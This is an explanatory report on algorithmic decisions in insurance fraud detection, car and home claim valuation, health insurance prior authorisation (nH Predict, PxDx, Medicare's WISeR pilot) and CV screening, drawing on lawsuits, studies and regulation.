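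Anomaly detection needs no labels because it looks for claims that differ from the rest. It can pick up a new kind of fraud, but unusual claims are often honest. For example, a violinist in a small flat may claim for an instrument worth more than everything else in the home. The method is also poor at finding common frauds, such as adding a few hundred dollars to a genuine repair bill, because those claims look normal.

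Network analysis uses information about who is connected to a claim. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues linked a few million claims to the policyholders, brokers, garages and damage experts involved. Their algorithm starts from known frauds and passes part of each one's score to the people and firms involved. Those people and firms then pass part of their scores to their other claims, and the process repeats until the scores settle. A garage that handled several known frauds gets a high score, which raises its other customers' scores. In these data, fraudulent claims tended to be connected to one another. A model using only network information outperformed one using only claim details, and combining the two worked best. Insurers can add other links, such as shared addresses and phone numbers.

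The network can make innocent people look suspicious because of their links to others. An honest driver may use a crooked garage because it is the nearest, and hundreds of strangers may share the address of a block of flats. If the original fraud labels are wrong, the network also spreads the mistake to people who had nothing to do with the first claim.

### When suspicion counts as fraud

Fremtind's records contained 1,582 claims that investigators had concluded were fraudulent and 1,800 that they had closed for lack of evidence. The company had refused another 148 claims and reported the customers for suspected money laundering. Goldar and colleagues trained a model to find claims like these 148. With only those cases as positive examples, the model found 53% of the suspected laundering cases in later data, averaged across scenarios in which investigators review about 2% to 6% of claims.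 When they added the other investigated claims as positive examples, including the 1,800 unproven ones, it found 65%. Choosing claims at random would have found about 4%.

So treating unproven suspicions as positive examples made the model better at its task, which was to predict the insurer's own conclusions. The researchers found no public record of any reported case leading to a prosecution for money laundering, and they warn that the evidence behind the labels varied in strength. Investigators had also used the code for unproven cases more often over time, so a carelessly trained model could have learned to recognise recent claims instead of suspicious ones. The researchers adjusted the mix of honest claims over time to reduce that risk.

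Checking a random sample of low-scoring claims is one way to find frauds that a model misses. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) instead proposes using a weighted lottery to choose which claims to investigate, so that a claim scored 0.20 is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one scored 0.01. In the paper's simulations, a model trained on claims chosen by lottery appeared to learn the true pattern of fraud, while one trained only on the top-scoring claims could fail to. But the lottery catches less fraud at first.

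### Forged photographs

The law firm Debevoise warns in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) that models such as Gemini 3 can now fabricate the photographs that insurers rely on to pay claims. Allianz UK (2026) has found fraudsters taking photographs of strangers' cars from the internet, with the number plates visible, and using AI to add damage. Admiral, another British insurer, has seen people claim twice for the same damaged car by changing the number plate in the picture, according to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*.

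Software can check a photograph for traces of an image generator, but small edits are hard to detect. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on 30,000 photographs, each with two edited versions. One was the direct output of an AI editing tool, and the other kept the edited patch but restored the original pixels everywhere else. The detectors relied on faint traces that the tool had left across the whole picture, so a forger who pastes only the fake dent onto the original photograph removes much of the evidence they use. Half of the edits covered no more than about 4% of the image, which is a plausible size for a dent.

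Genuine photographs can trigger alerts too, especially now that phones process pictures automatically. Older checks, such as searching for earlier copies of the picture or sending someone to look at the car, are slower but don't depend on detecting AI.

### Three wrong flags out of four

If we scale the earlier base-rate example up to 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent, the model flags 6,500. Only 1,600 of those, or about 25%, are fraudulent. The table compares that model with two better ones.

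| Share of frauds caught | Share of honest claims flagged | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 95% | 5% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| 80% | 1% | 1,600 | 980 | 62% |

Flagging fewer honest people greatly raises the share of flags that are right, while catching nearly all the fraud hardly changes it. If the insurer recorded all 6,500 flagged claims as fraud, its fraud rate would appear to be 6.5% instead of 2%, and three-quarters of the claims labelled as fraud in the next model's training data would be honest.

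Real data can be even more lopsided. Of the roughly 2.5 million claims in Fremtind's data, only 3,530 were in any of the suspicious categories. Reviewing 4% of the claims would mean 100,000 reviews, and at least 96% of those would be of claims that nobody had recorded as suspicious, though some of these may have been frauds that the company missed.

A quick check by an employee may not burden the claimant, but a full investigation can mean weeks of finding receipts, giving statements and waiting for inspectors while the car or roof goes unrepaired. Claimants without the savings to wait may accept a low offer or give up. The insurer then closes the claim for less than it owed, and may record the false positive as a saving.

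### *Huskey v. State Farm*

In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, under the Fair Housing Act. A second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the suit in March 2023. They allege that State Farm's software disproportionately sends Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny.

According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Huskey reported hail damage in June 2021 and waited more than a month for a reply. State Farm took nearly four months to approve payment, and then only for the inside of her home. Meanwhile, leaks from the unrepaired roof damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms. In March 2022, a storm blew the roof covering off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also insured with State Farm, filed claims on the same day. Wynn says her claim took about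 three months longer than the neighbour's, required more documents and inspections, and ended with less coverage. She estimates she dealt with State Farm employees at least 50 times.

The broader evidence comes from a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. State Farm asked 64% of Black respondents for extra material, compared with 46% of white respondents. It paid 30% of Black respondents within a month, compared with 39% of white respondents. According to the complaint, the odds of a gap arising by chance are under 1% for the requests for extra material and under 5% for the speed of payment.

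Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the survey relied on people's memories, and these percentages compare all Black respondents with all white respondents, whatever the size or type of loss. They also don't show that software caused the gap, because biased adjusters could produce the same figures without it. The homeowners therefore go too far when they call software "the only plausible cause". They are more convincing when they argue that investigating Black customers more often would pass the bias on to the next model. They cite the Center for Economic Justice, an advocacy group, which points out that insurers can't find fraud in claims they don't investigate.

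State Farm said in response to the suit that it treats all customers fairly and is "dedicated to paying what we owe, promptly and courteously", Courthouse News reported. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but let the central one continue. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her conclusion that the homeowners "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Kendall did not decide whether State Farm had discriminated.

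The case has moved slowly since then. In a February 2024 order, listed on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, another judge observed that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first phase of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to the tools that State Farm uses to sort claims. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that in January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and largely refused to make it hand over more evidence. Discovery was still going on in February 2026, and the court had not certified a class. The data that could show whether State Farm flags Black customers more often for similar losses are left for the second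 phase of discovery.

### Software that suggests what to pay

Insurers also use software to decide how much to offer. For a car that isn't worth repairing, the software typically finds similar cars for sale and adjusts their prices. State Farm's tool deducted a "typical negotiation adjustment", on the assumption that buyers haggle the price below the advertised one. If similar cars cost $20,000 and the deduction is 4%, the owner gets $800 less. Few people would hire a lawyer over $800, but the same deduction across 90,000 owners would total $72 million.

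About 90,000 Tennessee policyholders tried to sue together over the adjustment. Bongat (2026) reports in *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations* that a federal appeals court ruled against them by 10 votes to 7 in April, the sixth such court to block a class action of this kind. According to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026), the majority held that State Farm has a right to show that it paid individual owners a fair price. Simpson (2026) reports in *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey* that in September a federal judge in New Jersey refused to approve a similar class action against GEICO. These rulings don't decide whether the valuations were fair, but they mean that customers have to challenge individually the results of a formula that an insurer can apply to everyone.

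Injuries are harder to value than cars. Many motor insurers have used a program called Colossus, which suggests a settlement range based on the injuries and treatment the adjuster enters and partly on the insurer's own settings. Gilinsky and Marlow's *Protecting Policyholders as AI is Developed for Insurance Claims Handling* (2024) cites Colossus as a warning about AI and argues that insurers have used technology to raise profits while undervaluing claims. The paper takes the policyholders' side, but AI could plausibly undervalue claims without anyone intending it. Past settlements record what people accepted, which may be less than the insurer owed them. A model trained on settlements with people who couldn't afford to wait will learn to make low offers.

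### Why lawyers want the settings

American policyholders can often sue for bad faith when an insurer unreasonably refuses, delays or underpays a claim, and the damages can be far larger than the claim. Their lawyers want to see the insurer's software settings, because a setting that lowers every offer is harder to explain as an honest mistake than a single low offer.

In an Oregon case, *Strawn v. Farmers*, policyholders showed that the insurer's software automatically rejected medical costs above the 80th percentile. Such a cut-off rejects roughly the most expensive fifth of bills, whether or not the treatment was reasonable. The state's supreme court upheld an award that included $9 million in punitive damages (Inside Global Tech, *What happens when a computer denies your insurance coverage claim*, 2019).

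Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* also advises policyholders to ask for training data, because evidence that software was optimising payouts may support a claim of bad faith. Zelle LLP's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* tells insurers to prepare for questions about thresholds, training data, messages with suppliers, and how often staff override the software. A low override rate could mean that the software is good or that adjusters approve whatever it suggests. The difference matters because, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, most states have adopted some version of a model law that treats refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation as an unfair practice. An article in the National Law Review argues that a court order allowing such questions in a health insurance case should apply equally to property claims.

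Insurers often say this information is a trade secret. In August 2026 Alabama's supreme court required State Farm to disclose confidential material about how it revises or reduces damage estimates. The court allowed lawyers to share the material with those bringing similar cases, provided recipients keep it confidential. *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (Rabb, 2026) reports that business groups had warned of "unfettered, nationwide use" of the material. State Farm said it would have preferred a different outcome but appreciated the court's safeguards.

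Insurers can underpay claims without using AI. State Farm will pay $45 million after Oklahoma's insurance department found that it had failed to pay roof claims properly (Monies, 2026, *State Farm to Pay $45M After Oklahoma Insurance Investigation*). It has also settled more than 900 lawsuits over roofs in the state (Hand, 2026, *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma*). The state's attorney general is still suing, and alleges that State Farm deliberately used restrictive internal standards to reduce payouts (InsuranceNewsNet, *Hearing over civil case against State Farm*). A company can impose such standards through a memo as easily as through an AI model, though a court would usually find the memo easier to understand.

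### Insurers' own figures

The industry's main argument for automation is speed. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) credits AI with faster document review, estimates and routing. It gives average settlement times of 22.3 days for car claims, from the research firm JD Power, and 23.9 days for home claims. Both figures come from 2024 reports, and neither compares claims handled with AI to claims handled without it.

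The average wait can also fall while some people wait much longer. Suppose all 100,000 claimants in the earlier example used to wait 20 days. The insurer now pays the 93,500 unflagged claims in 5 days, and the 6,500 flagged ones take 90. The average falls to 10.5 days, but the 4,900 honest people whose claims were flagged wait more than four times as long as before.

Reported fraud savings need similar care because suspect claims aren't proven frauds. Recamara's *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* reports that Aviva, the British insurer, identified more than 18,400 "suspect" claims in 2025, which the article equates to £638,000 of fraud stopped every day. The record total was also the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva had bought. Allianz UK claimed to have combatted over 34,200 "insurance fraud cases" worth nearly £174 million in the same year, but three months earlier, *Allianz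 UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) had described them as "suspected" cases. Admiral's detected fraud rose by 71% to £86.8 million, which could mean more fraud, better detection or both. None of these totals shows how much AI contributed.

Estimates of all fraud, including undetected fraud, are less reliable. *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* (Hever, 2026) estimates that fraud costs American insurers $308 billion a year, including up to $45 billion in property and motor insurance, and costs each family roughly $700 in premiums. Divided among about 130 million households, $308 billion would be nearly $2,400 each and $45 billion about $350, so the $700 doesn't match either total. Hever runs a company that sells vehicle-inspection systems.

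Goldar and colleagues' study is better evidence than any of these totals because it tested a model on later claims and described its labels in detail. However, one of its three authors works for Fremtind, and the insurer wouldn't disclose how much the model outperformed its existing rules. Insurers could make their savings figures easier to judge by also publishing how many flagged claims they eventually paid in full and how long those customers waited.

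## Automated review of health insurance claims

Unlike car insurers, which deal with damage that has already happened, health insurers often decide whether to pay before the treatment, so a refusal can determine whether the patient gets treated.

*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, describes three kinds of review. Prior authorisation happens before treatment. Concurrent review happens during treatment, for example when an insurer decides whether to pay for a third week in a rehabilitation centre. Retrospective review happens after treatment, when the insurer decides whether to pay and how much.

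Many of these decisions depend on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. But a plan that excludes cosmetic surgery can refuse to pay for a facelift without asking a doctor. State laws on AI in health insurance mostly cover decisions about medical necessity.

### From request to decision

The most common task for software is to compare a request with the plan's coverage criteria. Suppose a plan covers a steroid injection in the spine only if the patient has been in pain for at least four weeks and other treatment has failed. The doctor's office sends diagnosis and procedure codes, along with the clinical notes. Software can check the codes against a list, and a language model can search the notes for how long the pain has lasted and what the patient has tried. If the request meets the criteria, the insurer can approve it within seconds.

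If the system finds no evidence in the medical record that a patient meets a criterion, either the patient doesn't meet it or the doctor didn't write it down. A system that treats a missing sentence as a failed criterion will refuse patients who qualify. Some of those refusals will be overturned on appeal because the doctor sends the missing page.

A nurse or doctor typically reviews the requests that the software didn't approve. The software therefore determines which cases the clinician sees, and it may also determine which passages of the notes they see.

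Some systems work without criteria. One kind uses the records of similar patients to predict how much care a patient should need. Another groups claims that share a feature so that a doctor can refuse them together. Lawsuits over one system of each kind are now in American courts.

### nH Predict

Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They can use traditional Medicare, which the government runs, or join a private insurer's Medicare Advantage plan. UnitedHealth sells such plans, and in 2020 it bought naviHealth, the company that built nH Predict.

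The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to a class action complaint described in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the company stopped again after 40.

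Even a very accurate prediction of this kind is a poor rule for when to stop paying. If half of the patients like Lokken need more than 19 days, an insurer that stops paying at 19 days will stop too early for half of them. The records of earlier patients may also partly reflect when their insurers stopped paying rather than when they recovered.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth let the prediction override patients' doctors. The company denies this. Its spokesman said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps staff and families plan care. He said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

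The most direct evidence in this dispute comes from naviHealth's internal documents, which the news site STAT reported on. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critic of the insurance industry recounts that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, though a target for a whole caseload would leave more room for individual patients. Employees would have had a strong reason to match the prediction, so it could have decided many cases even if UnitedHealth's statement is literally true.

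The families' lawyers filed the suit in Minnesota in November 2023, and it has since survived what Potter calls a major challenge. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict. The courts have not yet decided whether the company used the tool as the families allege. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

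### Nine successful appeals out of ten

News reports and social media posts often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims. Ten patients appeal and nine win, so the reversal rate is 90%. Nobody has re-examined the other 990 refusals. If all 990 were right, the insurer's error rate is 0.9%. If a fifth of them were wrong, the error rate is 20.7%. It reaches 90% only if 891 of the 990 were wrong, which assumes that patients who don't appeal have cases as good as those who do.

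Patients who appeal probably differ from those who don't, although it is hard to say which group has the better cases. A patient whose doctor is sure that the insurer made a mistake is more likely to appeal and to win. If most appeals are like that, 90% is far too high an estimate of how often denials are wrong. But appealing also takes energy, time and some knowledge of the system. An 88-year-old recovering alone from a stroke may have an excellent case and never appeal, and a family that can pay for another month of care may decide not to.

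A reversal is also an imperfect sign of an error. The insurer may have decided correctly on the file it had, then changed its decision when the doctor sent more records, or it may have paid because the appeal would have cost more than the treatment. An insurer can also uphold a wrong refusal. Lokken and his family lost several appeals, so the insurer's refusal would count as correct by the complaint's method.

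Even a perfect count of wrong refusals would not give the model's error rate, because it would omit wrong approvals and include mistakes that staff made without the model.

Figures for the whole market have the same limits. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, or about 6%, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, leaving about 2.8 million unappealed. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed at least 300,000 refusals, nearly a tenth of the total.

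In 2023, patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where Americans buy their own insurance. Insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that patients challenged, according to a KFF analysis reported in *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* (Recamara, 2026). The reversal rates of 44% in these marketplaces and 80% in Medicare Advantage do not show that Medicare Advantage insurers are wrong about twice as often, because the figures cover different kinds of decision and different people appealed.

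An insurer could estimate how many of its unappealed refusals are wrong by having independent clinicians review a random sample of them. The clinicians would not know what the insurer had decided, and would ask the patient's doctor for any missing records. Every file would have the same chance of being selected, including that of the stroke patient who never wrote a letter. If the clinicians judged 20% of the sample wrong, the best estimate would be that 198 of the 990 unappealed refusals were wrong. The insurer already has the files, so the main cost would be paying the clinicians for their time.

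### PxDx

Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", in retrospective review. It flagged claims whose procedure didn't match a diagnosis Cigna accepted for it, and a company doctor then signed off the refusals in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the doctors did this without opening patients' files, based on internal documents and former executives' accounts. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them.

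Their investigation found that Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 70 doctors for those two months.

A doctor who spends a minute on a list of 50 claims and then submits it averages 1.2 seconds per claim, so the average doesn't show whether doctors considered any claim separately.

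A diagnosis code is a crude summary. The patient may have a second condition that justifies the test, or a clerk may have entered the wrong code, and a doctor who doesn't open the patient's file can't discover either. Reading the file would add little if the test were useless for everyone with that diagnosis.

Patients sued Cigna in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether their allegations were true. Cigna calls the suit baseless and says that PxDx is not AI and applies to only a small subset of claims. PxDx may well not be AI, since a table is enough to match two codes, but that makes little difference to a patient with an unpaid bill. In a separate case, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without judging medical necessity individually. KFF notes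 that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients for improper refusals.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before providing a service. It handled fewer than 400,000 of these prior authorisation requests in 2023. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began testing a wider requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), until the end of 2031. It covers more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators.

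CMS hired technology companies to review prior authorisation requests with tools such as AI. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes two options for doctors. A doctor can request approval before the treatment, and approval generally guarantees payment. Or the doctor can treat the patient first and send the claim afterwards, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor risks not being paid.

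The companies have three days to answer a standard request and two for an urgent one, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2025). After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary or ask to discuss it with another clinician. Doctors whose requests succeed at least 90% of the time may earn an exemption. CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal.

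The payment terms have drawn the most criticism. Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. Some rules limit the incentive to refuse requests. According to the National Law Review, a company earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, and CMS takes the payment back if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce a company's pay, but only by 5–10%, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

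The first two rules depend on someone challenging the refusal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors successfully challenge 60 of them. The company loses its payment for those 60 but is still paid for the 40 wrong refusals that the doctors abandoned, which never appear in a reversal rate.

The launch went badly. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter said its problems were technical and didn't affect the clinical reviews.

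Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and together with one other company it refused more than 20,000. The refusals include requests with incomplete paperwork, which doctors could resubmit. A CMS official quoted in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what to submit.

AI may have had little to do with some of the problems. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Its online portal was still not working in February. Delays caused by a broken website harm a patient waiting for an injection as much as delays caused by a bad model, but they need a different fix.

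Doctors told CMS about patients crying in pain as they waited. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that patients who used to have a procedure within about two weeks now waited four to eight weeks for approval alone. These doctors and hospitals have an interest in ending the programme, but the CMS letters support their complaints about delay. As Hanson notes, the letters don't show that patients lost care they needed.

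The first independent study, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, compared the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the programme didn't change significantly. The data also include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the fall among people subject to WISeR may be larger.

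This is good evidence that WISeR reduced treatment, but much weaker evidence that it reduced waste, because the study can't show whether patients needed the care they went without, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* acknowledges. Refusing requests at random could produce a similar fall. Some of the missing injections may also have been delayed rather than cancelled.

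In May GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice. WISeR is still running, though opponents may try again to block its funding in the bill that replaces the current stopgap spending law, which expires on 11 December.

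### Who must make the refusal

Congress has yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and states have acted first. California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, requires a qualified healthcare practitioner to review decisions about medical necessity so that insurers don't leave them solely to software, according to the firm's summary. Insurers in California must also periodically assess and revise their AI tools to make them as accurate as possible, according to KFF.

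Other states have different safeguards. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorisation to base each decision on the patient's own history and circumstances, which would bar them from stopping payment merely because similar patients had gone home. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the systems at any time. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, counted nine states with laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the national association of insurance regulators. The bulletin covers every kind of insurance.

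These laws have a large gap because most Americans with job-based insurance are in plans that their employers fund directly, and a federal law called ERISA exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor hasn't said what that means when software does part of the reviewing.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage bar insurers from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and require a health professional to review any refusal based on medical necessity. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, requires private plans to have "an individual" with suitable expertise decide on refusals, but its rules don't mention AI. In 2025, many insurers also made a voluntary pledge to have medical professionals review clinical refusals.

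The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, while keeping general consumer protections. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override a state law by itself. Insurers therefore still have to comply with SB 1120 and similar laws.

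Requiring a clinician to make the decision protects patients only to the extent that the clinician reviews the claim carefully. Doctors also signed off on the 300,000 claims that Cigna refused, and experiments on how reviewers respond to software suggest that a signature alone may not change many outcomes. Rules such as Alabama's, which specify what the decision must be based on, give a patient more to use in court than a signature does.

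### Quick approvals and cheap refusals

Insurers have a reasonable case for checking some treatment in advance. Yaver (2026) concedes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, an essay otherwise critical of WISeR, that traditional Medicare can encourage doctors to order too many services because it pays them for each one. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. Hospitals have also begun using AI to write notes and choose billing codes, sometimes ones that pay more, and insurers could hardly check all of those claims by hand.

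Software is most useful to patients when it approves requests. If a system can approve 70 of 100 requests immediately, those patients don't wait, and clinicians have more time for the other 30. When the system approves a request by mistake, the insurer loses money, but the insurer can find such mistakes in its own records and has a strong incentive to look for them.

Mistaken refusals are different because the patient bears most of the cost. If an insurer refuses a $10,000 stay that a patient needs, and the patient has a 0.2% chance of appealing and a 90% chance of then winning, as the nH Predict complaint's figures suggest, the insurer saves $9,982 on average. At the 2023 appeal and success rates for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, it saves about $9,040. The true saving is smaller, because people with strong cases probably appeal more often than average and these sums leave out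 lawsuits and lost customers, but it would have to be far smaller for refusal to be unprofitable.

This doesn't show that insurers set out to refuse necessary care. But software could lead an insurer to refuse too many claims without anyone intending it, as with low offers on motor claims. Letting software approve claims but not refuse them helps only partly, since the insurer can still set very strict criteria for automatic approval and give its clinicians too little time to review the remaining claims.

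Patients can now use AI to write appeal letters, and if many more of them appeal, wrongful refusals may become more expensive. Medicare could discourage such refusals more directly in WISeR by paying the companies for each review, whatever they decide, or by auditing a random sample of uncontested refusals and reducing a company's pay in proportion to the share that were wrong.

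## Screening and ranking job candidates

An insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment normally has to tell the patient, who can then appeal. Many rejected job applicants hear nothing, so they can't tell whether a recruiter read their application and disliked it or never opened it.

### From advert to interview

Software can affect who gets hired before anyone applies. An employer that advertises online chooses an audience, and the advertising platform then shows the advert to people in that audience who are cheapest to reach and seem likely to respond. The advert may reach mostly men even if the employer didn't ask for that, for example because other advertisers have bid up the price of reaching young women. Women who never see the advert don't appear in the employer's records as rejected candidates.

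Job applications often start with qualifying questions, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence or the right to work in the country. A fixed rule rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer, whatever the rest of the application contains. These rules are easy to understand, but employers can write them carelessly. For example, a rule that requires five years' experience with a program released three years ago will reject everyone who answers truthfully.

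Software called a parser turns each CV into a standard record of jobs, dates, qualifications and skills. The parser illustrated in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) also masks personal information before a scoring model receives the record. If a parser records the wrong dates for a candidate's longest job, she may look inexperienced at every later step.

Next, software compares the record with the vacancy and ranks the applicants. Recruiters shortlist people from the ranking, sometimes after a test or an AI interview, and a hiring manager usually interviews the finalists. Recruiters also search a database of profiles for people who haven't applied and contact those near the top of the results, so people ranked far down may never hear about the vacancy.

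### Four ways to score an applicant

The simplest method counts how many of the vacancy's keywords appear in the CV. A common refinement, called TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight. It multiplies the number of times a word appears in a document by

log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

If "team" appears in 900 of 1,000 vacancies and "dialysis" in 10, their weights are ln(1,000/900) = 0.105 and ln(1,000/10) = 4.605. One mention of "dialysis" therefore counts as much as about 44 mentions of "team". Keyword matching takes little computing power and is easy to inspect, but a nurse who wrote "renal replacement therapy" instead gets no credit for dialysis.

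Text embeddings help with this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then measures how closely two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

If each text is represented by only two numbers, a vacancy at (3, 4) and a CV at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while a CV at (5, 0) gets 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A CV can be similar to a vacancy even if the applicant is unsuitable. An applicant who pastes the advert into her CV will look like an excellent match, and the sentence "I have never worked in dialysis" can raise a CV's similarity to a dialysis vacancy because both texts mention dialysis.

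Companies can also train a model on people they have already hired. The best-known example is Amazon's recruiting tool, which its developers began in 2014 with ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and which the company had abandoned by early 2017. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version from pymetrics, a supplier that has applicants play online games to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Such a model learns how the employer's staff differ from everyone else, but not how its good staff differ from its bad ones. If most of the staff are 25 and react quickly, the model may favour quick reactions whether or not the job needs them.

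Finally, an employer can ask a language model to grade CVs, and the result depends on how the employer asks. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four language models 210 constructed CVs for 14 jobs, varying the CVs by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. The models' scores out of 100 reflected these changes better than their decisions to shortlist or reject. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it still shortlisted the weaker CV every time. When the researchers asked the models to check requirements one by one, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the missing ones.

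The same score also means different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that changes models but keeps its pass mark at 60 may therefore unintentionally change how many people it rejects.

### Rejected without a reader

Positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need about 200 hours. If she reads only the top 100, which takes about a day, the other 2,304 people are rejected on their rank alone, like the 380 in the earlier example.

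A low rank hurts an applicant's chances less when fewer people apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking.

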